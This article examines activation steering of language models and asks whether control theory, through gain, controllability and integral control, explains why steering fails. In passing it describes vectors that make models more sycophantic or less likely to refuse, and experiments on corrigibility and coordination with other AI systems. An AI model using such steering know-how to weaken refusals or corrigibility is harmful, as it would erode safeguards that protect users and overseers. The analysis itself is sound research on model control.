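# Can control theory explain when steering a language model fails?

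## Steering a language model from the inside, and three ways it fails

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Activation steering changes the model's behaviour while it runs by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. This can make the model more flattering, for example, or less likely to refuse requests. Leaving the vector out undoes the change. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older methods, fine-tuning (which changes the network's weights) and prompting (which changes the input text).

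Steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. The vector may have no effect, it may lower a behaviour but be unable to raise it, or it may produce the opposite of what the operator intended. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how inputs drive a system through successive states, already has concepts for inputs that fail to change an output. Whether those concepts explain the steering failures or only rename them depends on what happens after the vector is added and before the text is finished.

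### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

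Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes a correction and adds it:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h)), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′)).

The residual stream is the running vector h at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. A vector that an operator adds therefore stays in the sum to the end, unless later layers add something that cancels it.

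"Norm" stands for normalisation, which rescales the copy of the stream that each part reads but leaves the stream itself unchanged. A common version divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling the stream's length doesn't change what each part reads.

After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum over all tokens. The program draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) illustrates one such pass with a booking assistant that has written "after" and is about to write "noon". The choice is still generic at layer 8 and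 has essentially settled by layer 24, so a push in the middle layers arrives while the choice is still open.

### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector could change a model's behaviour if the linear representation hypothesis is right that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its prominence partly to the older finding that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed direction encoded gender. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, but it has counterexamples, such as the circle on which several models place the days of the week. The weak form covers only some features, so it is hard to refute, and success with one behaviour doesn't guarantee success with another. Barez and colleagues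 treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

"Linear" can also mean either that a simple linear formula applied to the stream measures the concept, or that adding a direction to the stream changes the concept's expression in the output. A proof connects the two meanings, but Lee and colleagues point out that it covers only the last layer, and steering usually takes place in the middle layers. A direction can therefore detect a behaviour well but steer it poorly. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering can work without perfect linearity, as long as the network has places where an addition has a predictable effect. A steering failure is a reason to doubt that the network has such places.

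### Building and applying a steering vector

The standard recipe is a difference of means. An experimenter collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (mean with the behaviour) − (mean without it).

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds the two sets from questions with two lettered answers. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and "yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The model processes the question twice, once followed by the letter of the corrigible answer and once followed by the other letter. Only the letter differs, so subtraction cancels the effects of topic and wording, and averaging over hundreds of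 pairs reduces the noise left by any single pair. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) instead uses free text, comparing 500 responses that display a trait with 500 that display its opposite or that the model produced from an empty prompt. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared the difference of means with several more elaborate ways of extracting a direction. On open-ended questions, the difference of means did best on most datasets and second best on the rest.

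Applying the vector v changes h to h + αv, where the steering coefficient α sets the sign and size of the change. Panickssery and colleagues add αv at every position after the user's prompt, at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, which they chose after trying every layer. When a user told that model that people should eat only dessert, steering with the sycophancy vector at α = 2 produced a reply calling this a great idea, while α = −2 produced a warning about sugar and fat.

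Neither the layer nor the coefficient carries over from one model to another. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that the best layers were roughly a third to a half of the way up in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and about two thirds of the way up in a fourth, Qwen2.5 7B. The residual stream also differs in length between layers and between models, so α = 1 may be a much larger change, relative to the stream, in some places than in others. Raj therefore reports the length of αv as a fraction of the stream's typical length at that layer.

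### Two ways to score the result

An experiment needs a score, y, for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For two-option questions, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) computes y from the model's output as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the same total, so this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, called the log-odds. The two answers are equally likely at y = 0, and the one that shows the behaviour is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at y = 1.

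Panickssery and colleagues report the probability of the matching answer rather than its log-odds, which affects the shape of the curve. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising them from 3 to 4 increases it only from 0.95 to 0.98. A probability curve that levels off near the top may therefore still be climbing steadily in log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that effects are approximately linear for coefficients between −1 and 1 and taper off beyond that range. This pattern fits a model in which the log-odds shift in proportion to α and the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

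Free text has no answer letter to check, so experimenters ask a second language model, the judge, to rate each response. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 10. A judge's ratings come closer to measuring what a user would notice, but they also include the judge's own errors.

The same vector can work on one of the two scores and fail on the other. Raj selected 55 steering settings across four models and seven behaviours, and 48 of them moved the two-option score the intended way on fresh questions. The results were less consistent in free text, which Raj tested for three of the behaviours. Judged sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 under negative steering but did not rise under positive steering (2.51). Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08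 under both negative and positive steering. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and no human checked the judge, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Still, whether steering fails depends on the combination of model, vector and score.

### What large doses do

Raising α strengthens the behaviour only up to a point, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain by normalisation. After the last layer, the steered stream is the sum of the original h, the added αv, and the later layers' response. Those layers read normalised copies of the stream, so their response stays bounded as αv grows. Eventually αv dominates the sum, the final normalisation removes its length, and the logits approach the product of Norm(v) and the unembedding matrix. This product does not depend on the prompt, so the next-token probabilities become the same whatever the user asked, with most of the probability on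 a few tokens. At α = 200, the most likely tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

Damage begins much earlier. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for an idealised, perfectly trained model, the average prediction error grows with the square of α near zero. The error of such a model is already at its minimum, so steering in either direction increases it. Their experiments on real models show the same U-shape around zero, and a plateau at extreme values of α, where the prompt no longer matters. Raj chose steering settings that kept estimated losses on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points. At those settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell by ten points on average, although most individual drops were within statistical error.

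An intervention that is too strong can produce degraded output, meaning text that is repetitive, incoherent or invalid. This makes failures harder to study, because a judge may give such text a low rating for refusal or flattery when it merely lacks a proper answer. A bend in the curve is therefore evidence about the behaviour only where the text is still intact.

### Layers as steps of a process

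Control theory describes a system by its state, input and output. The state is whatever the next step depends on, which in a heated room is the temperature of the air and walls. The input is what an operator can change, here the heater's setting. The output is the quantity the operator cares about, here the thermometer's reading.

Amo Alonso and Pavone apply this description to a transformer by treating each layer as one step in time. The state h is the residual stream at all token positions. Without steering, the prompt sets the starting state and the layers carry it forward. Steering adds an input u between two layers, so the next layer works on h + u. An ordinary steering vector is about the simplest possible input, u = αv at a single layer, chosen in advance regardless of the state. Amo Alonso and Pavone prefer feedback, in which a controller estimates the behaviour from the stream at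 each layer and steers only as much as necessary.

The output is the behaviour score y. Plotting y against α gives the dose-response curve, and its slope is the gain, the change in score per small change in coefficient. Tan and colleagues summarise a whole curve in one number, steerability, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

### Three shapes of failure

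Suppose an experimenter builds an apology vector from texts with and without apologies, and scores the model by y, the log-odds of an apologetic answer over an unapologetic one. Without steering, y = −1.0, so the model is more likely not to apologise. The table gives made-up scores at five steering coefficients for one vector that works and three that fail.

| Dose-response curve | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | α = +2 | Slope of fitted line |
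|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Flat | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.04 |
| One-way | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.53 |
| Wrong way | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −0.75 |

In the flat case, the gain is close to zero at every dose that leaves the text intact, so the behaviour can't be steered, at least with this vector at this layer.

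In the one-way case, the curve moves on only one side of zero. Subtracting the apology vector suppresses apologies at full strength, but adding it has almost no effect. The fitted slope of 0.53 looks like moderate success, so a single steerability number can completely hide this failure. The results of Panickssery and colleagues for Llama 2 13B Chat show a similar pattern. The average probability of answers that favour coordinating with other AI systems was 0.20 at α = −1, 0.22 without steering and 0.39 at α = +1. The asymmetry remains after converting to log-odds, which adjusts for the compression of probabilities near zero but is only a rough procedure for averages. The change is then 0.12 downwards and 0.82 upwards. For sycophancy in the same model, subtracting the vector had the larger effect, with averages of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60 at the same three settings. Each average is based on 50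 questions.

A curve that slopes the wrong way has negative gain, so adding more of the apology vector produces fewer apologies. This can happen on a single prompt or on average across prompts. An anti-steerable example is a single prompt on which the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Tan and colleagues found such prompts for every behaviour they tested, and for some behaviours almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. An inverted steering vector detects the behaviour well but lowers it on average across prompts when an operator adds it.

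Averaging across prompts can also make one failure look like another. If half the prompts respond with a slope of +0.75 and half with −0.75, the mean curve is flat, although every prompt responds strongly. We need a separate curve for each prompt to tell an unsteerable behaviour from a divided one.

There are three competing explanations for these curves. In the control-theoretic account, a flat curve means that no permitted input can produce the behaviour; a one-way curve means that the response saturates, so a larger input changes the output little or not at all; and a wrong-way curve means that the gain has changed sign with the dose or the prompt. The second explanation is that the vector is at fault. It may not match the behaviour because, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, a direction taken from a limited set of contrasting texts can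 pick up other features that occur alongside the behaviour. The third explanation is that the vector is sound, but later layers or later parts of the text offset its effect.

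## The case that control theory explains the failures

The control-theoretic account attributes all three failures to one quantity, the gain, and to the limits on what an operator can add. Its supporters cite jet engines as a precedent. Aerospace engineers in the mid-twentieth century made these engines reliable without a full mathematical solution of their behavior, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them through feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone want to treat language models the same way, and call their proposal Controllable AI.

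The framework splits a language model into four processes, each nested inside the next: attention across tokens, the stack of layers, the generation loop and the conversation with the user. Each step of an outer process requires a complete run of the processes inside it. Steering acts on the layers, while a judge scores only the output of the generation loop.

The feedback controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone prefer has two parts, a sensor and an actuator. The sensor is a linear formula, fitted to labelled activations, that measures the strength of a feature such as toxicity. The actuator adds the smallest vector that brings the reading into a chosen band. This vector points along the sensor's direction, so it always moves the reading the right way, but the finished text may not change to match. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe their framework as "far from being a finished theory" and don't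 derive the three steering failures from it, but their equations are enough to derive them.

### One formula for the gain

With steering, the residual stream changes from layer to layer according to

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l), l) + u(l),

where F is the correction that layer l computes and u(l) is the operator's input, equal to αv at the steered layer and zero at all the others. The behaviour score y is a function of the final stream.

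Suppose the operator raises α by a small amount ε. The stream at the steered layer moves by εv. The next layer passes this change on and adds its own reaction to it, so the change becomes (I + F′)εv, where F′ is the matrix of the layer's partial derivatives and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Each further layer multiplies the change by another such factor. The product of all these factors is J, the Jacobian of the remaining layers, which converts a small change at the steered layer into the resulting change at the end. The gradient ∇y lists how much the score changes per unit of change in each entry of the final stream. Together they give the gain on prompt x at dose α:

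g(α, x) = ∇y · J · v.

The steering vector v is fixed, but J and ∇y depend on the prompt and the dose because the layers are nonlinear. The dose-response curve is the output at zero dose plus the gain g integrated from zero up to the dose α: y(α) = y(0) + ∫ g dα.

The three failures correspond to three patterns in g: it stays close to zero at every usable dose, vanishes on one side of α = 0, or is negative.

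The gain can be positive, zero or negative even in a stream with only two entries. Let v = (1, 0), and suppose the remaining layers turn it into Jv = (0.6, 0.8). A score with gradient (1, 0) has a gain of 0.6. With gradient (0.8, −0.6) the gain is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and with gradient (0, −1) it is −0.8.

A zero gain can have several causes. If the model corrects the intervention, the later layers shrink Jv to almost nothing. If the vector doesn't match the behaviour, Jv may be large but at right angles to ∇y. The score may also have stopped responding to anything, so that ∇y is close to zero. The formula is compatible with both rival explanations because it is just the chain rule, which holds for any differentiable network. To compete with them, the control-theoretic account must include the stronger claim that every permitted input fails for an unsteerable behaviour, not just the one vector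 the experimenter tried.

A flat curve for one vector is weak evidence that the behaviour is out of reach, because most vectors have little effect. The gain is the dot product of v and w, where w = Jᵀ∇y. The best vector of a given length points along w, and every vector at right angles to w has zero gain. In a stream with 4,096 entries, these zero-gain vectors form a space of 4,095 dimensions. *Activation Flow* (2026) extends the count to several prompts. If an experimenter tracks q logits on each of k prompts, the vectors that change none of them at small doses form a space of 4,096 − qk dimensions, or 4,076 for two logits and ten prompts. A random vector typically has about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the best possible gain.

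In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) tested the gain formula on GPT-2-large, an older model with fewer than a billion parameters. For tasks such as toxicity and sentiment, they computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer and predicted the gain of a small push along it. They then pushed the real model in both directions and measured how far the final stream moved along the concept's direction. The predicted and measured gains ranked the layers almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00.

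Such agreement would be nearly automatic with the full Jacobian. Nettasinghe and Joseph used a compressed version with 32 dimensions instead of the stream's 1,280, so the result means that very little of the network's complexity affects the gain. The average rank correlation also rose with model size, from 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.81 in the next and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that linear approximations of single layers work well in other architectures too. But the GPT-2 experiments used small pushes and scored the stream rather than the text. They support the formula near α = 0 but don't show what happens at the doses where steering fails.

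### How the gain varies

For the gain to change sign, J or ∇y must change substantially between prompts or doses. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* using the second derivative of a loss. The loss is minus the log-probability of a word that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Its second derivative with respect to the steering vector is a matrix with two parts. One part contains J twice and is large where the later layers strongly amplify a push. The other comes from the nonlinearity of the layers.

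The curvature varied widely between directions. In 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, covering three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. *FishBack* (2026) also finds large differences between directions in a closely related matrix, which measures how far a push moves the model's prediction. Two steering vectors of equal length can therefore have very different effects on the model.

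Azizi and colleagues then steered with only the component of the ordinary difference-of-means vector that lies along the 15 directions of highest curvature. This component typically made up 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. Steering with it made a word for the opposite behaviour more likely than the intended word on 53 to 100% of prompts, depending on the combination. They conclude that J amplifies these directions in ways that depend on the prompt rather than the behaviour, and that this causes anti-steering.

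The numbers are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. The measure Azizi and colleagues define compares the two words under steering without subtracting their difference before steering, so the unsteered model may already have preferred the wrong word. The 53% rate is also barely more than half. And a large second derivative means the gain changes quickly, which can happen without the gain crossing zero.

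### Why the textbook tests give no useful answer

In its textbook form, controllability concerns the state. A system is state controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other. For linear systems there is an exact test. Let the state x have n entries and follow x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A and B are fixed matrices. An input at the last step adds a multiple of B. An input one step earlier has passed through A once, so it adds a multiple of AB, and so on. After n steps, the inputs can have produced any combination of the columns of

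[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B].

The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning n independent columns. *Classical controllability* gives this as the Kalman rank condition.

In a simple example, a cart's velocity adds to its position at every step, and an operator's push adds to its velocity. If the state is written as (position, velocity), then B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1). These vectors are independent, so the cart is controllable even though the operator never changes its position directly. From rest at position 0, a push of 3 followed by a push of −2 brings it to position 3 with velocity 1.

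The rank test gives only a yes or a no. The controllability Gramian measures the effort:

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aⁿ⁻¹B)(Aⁿ⁻¹B)ᵀ.

The smallest sum of squared inputs that takes the system from zero to a state z in n steps is zᵀW⁻¹z. For the cart and the target (3, 1), this is 13, or 3² + 2². If W is very small in some direction, the system can in theory reach states in that direction, but only with very large inputs.

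Control theory has versions of both tools for systems like a transformer, which has a different Jacobian at each layer instead of one fixed A. But the test's result is known in advance. An operator who can add any vector at the last layer can reach every state there by adding the difference between the desired stream and the current one. If the operator can only scale one fixed vector at one layer, varying α moves the stream there along a straight line, which the later layers bend into a curve. A curve can't fill a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the system fails the test. Even with a separate coefficient at each of 32 layers, the set of reachable states would have at most 32 dimensions. These results are the same for flattery and refusal, so they can't explain why one is easier to steer than the other.

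Output controllability concerns the values of y instead. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) draws the same distinction for Mamba, a language model built on linear recurrences instead of attention. For small changes, the output version of the Gramian is a sum of squared gains. If the gains at m layers are g₁ to gₘ, changing the score y by Δy requires steering coefficients whose squares add up to at least (Δy)² / (g₁² + … + gₘ²). Nettasinghe and Joseph use this formula to spread steering over several layers. Raising y by 2 at a single layer with gain 0.5 takes a coefficient of 4, whose square is 16. Spreading the change over four such layers takes a coefficient of 1 at each, and the squares add up to 4.

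According to this formula, an operator can reach any score with a large enough dose, as long as the gain isn't zero. In practice, the text becomes incoherent before the dose gets that large, so the question has to be which scores the operator can reach with doses that keep the text coherent.

Applying this question to the made-up apology scores in the previous section, with α between −2 and 2, separates the failures. The working vector reaches scores from −3.0 to 1.0. The flat vector reaches only −1.1 to −0.9, and the one-way vector reaches −3.0 to −0.9. The wrong-way vector reaches −2.4 to 0.6, so at α = −2 it makes an apology more likely than not. Its reachable set is nearly as good as the working vector's, and it fails only because the operator pushes in the wrong direction.

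Amo Alonso and Pavone treat prompts as the inputs to a conversation. The conversation's reachable set contains every feature value that some sequence of prompts can produce within n exchanges. They also consider the set of values reachable from every starting context. A single context can make that set empty, so they relax the requirement to values reachable from a chosen fraction of contexts and estimate the resulting set by sampling. The same relaxation suits steering, where an operator may accept a vector that works on 90% of prompts.

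### Ceilings, rectifiers and drift

At least three mechanisms can make a response go only one way, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest case is a ceiling, such as the compression of probabilities near 1. If the log-odds are 3 without steering and each unit of α adds 1, then α = 2 raises the probability by 0.04, while α = −2 lowers it by 0.22. Switching to log-odds, or testing prompts on which the behaviour is less common, removes this kind of asymmetry. Proofs about steering strength by Taimeskhanov and colleagues imply that normalisation can impose a further limit inside the network.

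A rectifier passes signals of one sign and blocks the other, as a diode does with current. The MLP in each layer contains many units that behave roughly like this. The simplest is ReLU, which computes max(0, z). Suppose subtracting the apology vector switches on a unit that suppresses apologies, so that y = −1 − max(0, −α). The score is −3 at α = −2 and stays at −1 for every positive α. Since −1 is nowhere near the score's upper limit, a different vector that acts through other units might still raise it. The bend, which is at α = 0 here, would come at a different dose on prompts where the unit starts further from its threshold.

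Drift is motion that a system makes whether or not anyone applies an input. Lewis (2001), in *A brief on controllability of nonlinear systems*, gives a standard example, which in the notation used here is

x1′ = x2², x2′ = u,

where the prime means rate of change and u lies between −1 and 1. The operator pushes x2, and x2 in turn moves x1. Start with both at zero. Applying u = 1 for one second takes x2 to 1 and x1 to 1/3. Applying u = −1 for another second returns x2 to 0, but x1 continues to 2/3. Swapping the two pushes gives exactly the same x1, because squaring removes the sign. Whatever the operator does, x1 never falls.

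The operator can still reach every point in the two-dimensional region where x1 is at least |x2|³/3. Because this region has an interior, Lewis calls the system accessible. But the starting point lies on the region's edge, with unreachable points right next to it, so the system is not controllable.

Kalman's test doesn't detect this region. Close to the start, x2² is negligible, so the linear approximation has A = 0 and B = (0, 1), and the rank is 1 instead of 2. Nonlinear theory uses Lie brackets. The bracket [X, Y] of two motions describes where a system ends up after following X, then Y, then X backwards, then Y backwards, each for the same short time. If the order of the motions makes no difference, the system returns to its start and the bracket is zero. *Nonlinear Controllability* (2017) uses parking as an example. A car can't drive sideways, but alternating between steering and driving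 moves it sideways into a gap. For linear systems, the brackets reduce to the columns AB, A²B and so on of Kalman's matrix, up to sign.

The bracket of X and Y is [X, Y] = (DY)X − (DX)Y, where D is the matrix of partial derivatives. In the example, the drift is f = (x2², 0) and the input motion is g = (0, 1), so [f, g] = (−2·x2, 0), which is zero at the start. Bracketing again gives [g, [f, g]] = (−2, 0). This direction and g are independent, which is enough for accessibility in a two-dimensional system.

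But (−2, 0) points towards lower x1, where the system can't go. The bracket manoeuvre requires running each motion backwards, and the operator can reverse the push but not the drift. Glad (2014), in *Linear Systems 2014, Lecture 3*, remarks that systems with drift often have "one-sided" reachable sets for this reason. Lewis (2008), in *Controllability*, treats a more general example in which x2 is a list of numbers and x1′ is any quadratic function of them. With a single x1, the system is controllable only if that function takes both positive and negative values. He also notes that an efficient algorithm can decide accessibility, but deciding controllability is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for it probably doesn't exist. Calculation alone is therefore unlikely to settle whether a transformer is controllable.

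A transformer has drift in this sense, because each layer adds its correction F whether or not anyone is steering. If a behaviour depends on something like the square of the quantity that v changes, adding and subtracting v will both raise it. Raj's hallucination scores fit this pattern, since they rose by about the same amount whether the vector was added or subtracted, but damaged text could also produce it. However, drift is an obstacle only to an operator who can't push x1 directly. Steering can add any vector to the stream, so a drift explanation needs evidence that, whichever vector the operator picks, the behaviour responds only through the later layers.

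### Two doses for one score

Sign reversal raises a separate problem, which is easiest to see in a formula. Let

y = α − α²/4.

The gain is 1 − α/2, which is positive below α = 2 and negative above it. The score therefore peaks at α = 2, where it equals 1, so no dose produces a score of 1.2. A score of 0.75 occurs at α = 1, where the gain is 0.5, and again at α = 3, where the gain is −0.5.

Process engineers call this input multiplicity. *Globally stable control systems for processes with input multiplicities* (2016) defines it as two or more inputs that give the same steady output, with a gain that changes sign as the operating point moves.

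Now let an integral controller choose the dose. Such a controller accumulates past errors. At each update it measures y, compares it with the target r, and sets the new dose to α + k(r − y). With k = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Target r | Starting α | α after 5 updates | α after 10 updates | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.97 | settles at 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 2.72 | 2.31 | settles at 1 |
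| 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.33 | 4.36 | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.52 | 2.07 | grows without limit |

Near α = 1, each update multiplies the remaining distance by about 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the error shrinks toward zero. Near α = 3, the gain is negative and the factor is 1.25, so the distance grows. If the controller starts just below 3, α falls to 1. If it starts just above 3, the score is too low, so the controller raises α, which lowers the score further. With k = −0.5, the controller settles at 3 and moves away from 1.

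With a target of 1.2, the error is at least 0.2 at every dose, so the controller raises the dose α by at least 0.1 at each update and never stops. Engineers call this windup. After 18 updates α has passed 3, and it then keeps climbing even if the operator lowers the target to 0.75.

Logemann, Ryan and Townley (1998), in *Integral Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems Subject to Input Saturation*, state the classical result behind this example. In a stable linear system with one input and one output, the steady-state gain G(0) is the eventual change in output per unit of constant input. An integral controller will bring the output to any constant target if k is small enough and k·G(0) is positive. The operator needs to know only the sign of G(0), and can find it by applying a constant input and watching the response. Logemann and colleagues extend the result to inputs that saturate,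 provided the limited input can produce the target. The target of 1.2 violates the same kind of condition.

So little knowledge is enough because a small k makes the controller slow. The system then settles almost completely between adjustments, so only its steady response matters, as Simpson-Porco (2020) explains in *Analysis and Synthesis of Low-Gain Integral Controllers for Nonlinear Systems*. He also proves a nonlinear version. With one input, one output and a fixed k, it requires the slope of the steady response to keep the same sign and stay bounded away from zero over the whole operating range. The formula above meets this condition only for doses that stay below 2 by some margin.

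*Controller Design for Processes with Unmeasured Disturbances Changing the Steady-State Gain Sign* (2009) says it is well known that no linear controller with integral action can stabilise a process whose steady-state gain may change sign. It describes an emissions treatment unit in a chemical plant, where large changes in the hydrogen feed can switch the fuel mixture between lean and rich, which reverses the gain. A linear controller can still work there if it reacts strongly enough to keep the process close to its target, where the gain doesn't reverse.

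An operator who uses the same positive α on every prompt assumes, like a controller with a fixed k, that the gain has the same sign on every prompt. On an anti-steerable prompt, feedback makes the error worse, because the controller responds to a falling score by increasing the dose, which lowers the score further. If the control-theoretic account is right, the remedy is to measure the sign of the gain first. For a log-odds score, this takes one forward pass slightly above the current dose and one slightly below. Flipping the sign of α on prompts with negative gain should then correct many wrong-way effects without a new vector.

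### Where a language model departs from the theory

Amo Alonso and Pavone accept that linear control theory cannot be applied to the layers' dynamics as a whole, because the layers are too high-dimensional and nonlinear. Three narrower assumptions also fail, to different degrees.

The first is smoothness. Within a single forward pass, a transformer is smooth or nearly so, and the gain formula holds. It stops holding when the program picks a token because, as Amo Alonso and Pavone note when discussing training, no gradient passes through sampling. If the program always picks the most likely token, a tiny change in α usually leaves the text unchanged. Occasionally it changes a token, and every later token may then differ, so a judge's rating can jump. If the program samples at random, the average rating over many responses does change smoothly with α, but its slope includes the influence of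 each token on all later tokens, which the single-pass formula leaves out.

Sampling also makes the meaning of "reachable" unclear, because almost any text has a probability above zero. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) raises this point about an early proof by Soatto and colleagues that every meaningful state of a language model is reachable in theory. The proof rests on strong assumptions, and the probability of reaching a given state may be negligible. For steering, a reachable set should therefore contain average scores, or outcomes above some minimum probability.

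The second difficulty is that the theorems about integral control assume a process that runs until it settles. A model with 32 layers stops after 32 steps, and since every layer has its own weights, there is no steady state for it to approach. An operator can get around this by treating each complete run of the model as one step and adjusting α between runs, so that the dose-response curve takes the place of the steady response. *Low-Gain Stability of Projected Integral Control for Input-Constrained Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2021) proves a stability result of the same kind for systems that move in discrete steps and have limited inputs, so discrete steps are not an obstacle in themselves.

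Theorems about reachability are harder to transfer from continuous-time systems to a stack of layers. In *A Controllability Counterexample*, Elliott (2005) constructs continuous-time systems that are not controllable, although their step-by-step approximations are. The residual update h + F(h) has the form of such an approximation, so a reachability result proved for continuous time may be false for the layers of a language model.

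The third assumption is that the operator knows the output map, meaning a formula for y from which to calculate ∇y. For log-odds, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix provide this formula. For a judge's ratings of free text, the operator has no usable formula and must estimate the gain by comparing responses at different doses. If ratings of single responses have a standard deviation of one point and the true difference between two doses is 0.1 points, the operator needs about 800 responses at each dose to be reasonably confident of even the sign of the gain, because only then is the true difference twice the standard error of its estimate.

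## The case that badly matched directions explain the failures

The simplest alternative to the control-theoretic account is that steering fails because the steering vector doesn't match the intended behavior. An experimenter who wants more apologies computes a direction from example texts, but that direction may represent something else, or represent apologies on only some prompts. Adding it then has little effect or the wrong effect, even if the network would respond well to a better vector. The milder version of this explanation is that a good direction exists but the experimenter's method doesn't find it. The stronger version is that no single direction in the model represents apology on every prompt, so no method could find one.

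### Steering results prompt by prompt

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues measured the slope of the dose-response curve separately for each prompt, using 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of test questions written by a language model. Each dataset tests one behaviour, such as accepting a change of goals or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. They built a difference-of-means vector from 40% of each dataset, used another 10% to choose the layer, and tested the vector on the remaining half. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, which differ in architecture and training data.

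The slopes of individual prompts tend to cluster around one positive value for behaviours that steer well, but often form two clusters for behaviours that steer badly. In some datasets, one cluster has negative slopes, so the vector has the intended effect on one group of prompts and the opposite effect on the other.

The groups differ partly in the format of their answers. Each question labels its two answers (A) and (B), and in many datasets the answers are Yes and No. Tan and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the answer that matched the behaviour was A about as often as B, but many vectors still worked better when that answer had one particular label. The vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the matching answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. It was also generally easier to steer towards the matching answer when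 it was Yes than when it was No.

A steering vector that also promotes an answer letter can make some prompts anti-steerable. Suppose each unit of the vector raises the log-odds of the behaviour by b and the log-odds of the letter A over B by c. The gain is b + c when the matching answer is A and b − c when it is B. With b = 0.2 and c = 1, the gains are 1.2 and −0.8. If A and B are each the matching answer on half the prompts, the average gain is still positive, but half the prompts are anti-steerable, even though nothing in the network has saturated or reversed.

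Answer format explains a large share of the variation between prompts in some datasets. In others, most of the variation remains unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also found that the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. We would expect this correlation more if failures come from the example texts or the concept than if they depend on the details of one network's layers. But models trained on similar text may also develop similar layers, so the correlation doesn't rule out the layers as the cause.

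For many behaviours, the median slope was close to zero. Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers for the worst datasets and found almost the same best layers as before, so the choice of layer probably did not cause the poor results. They suggest three other explanations: the datasets may be too small or of poor quality, the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or the model may represent what the experimenter treats as one behaviour as several. They did not test these explanations against each other.

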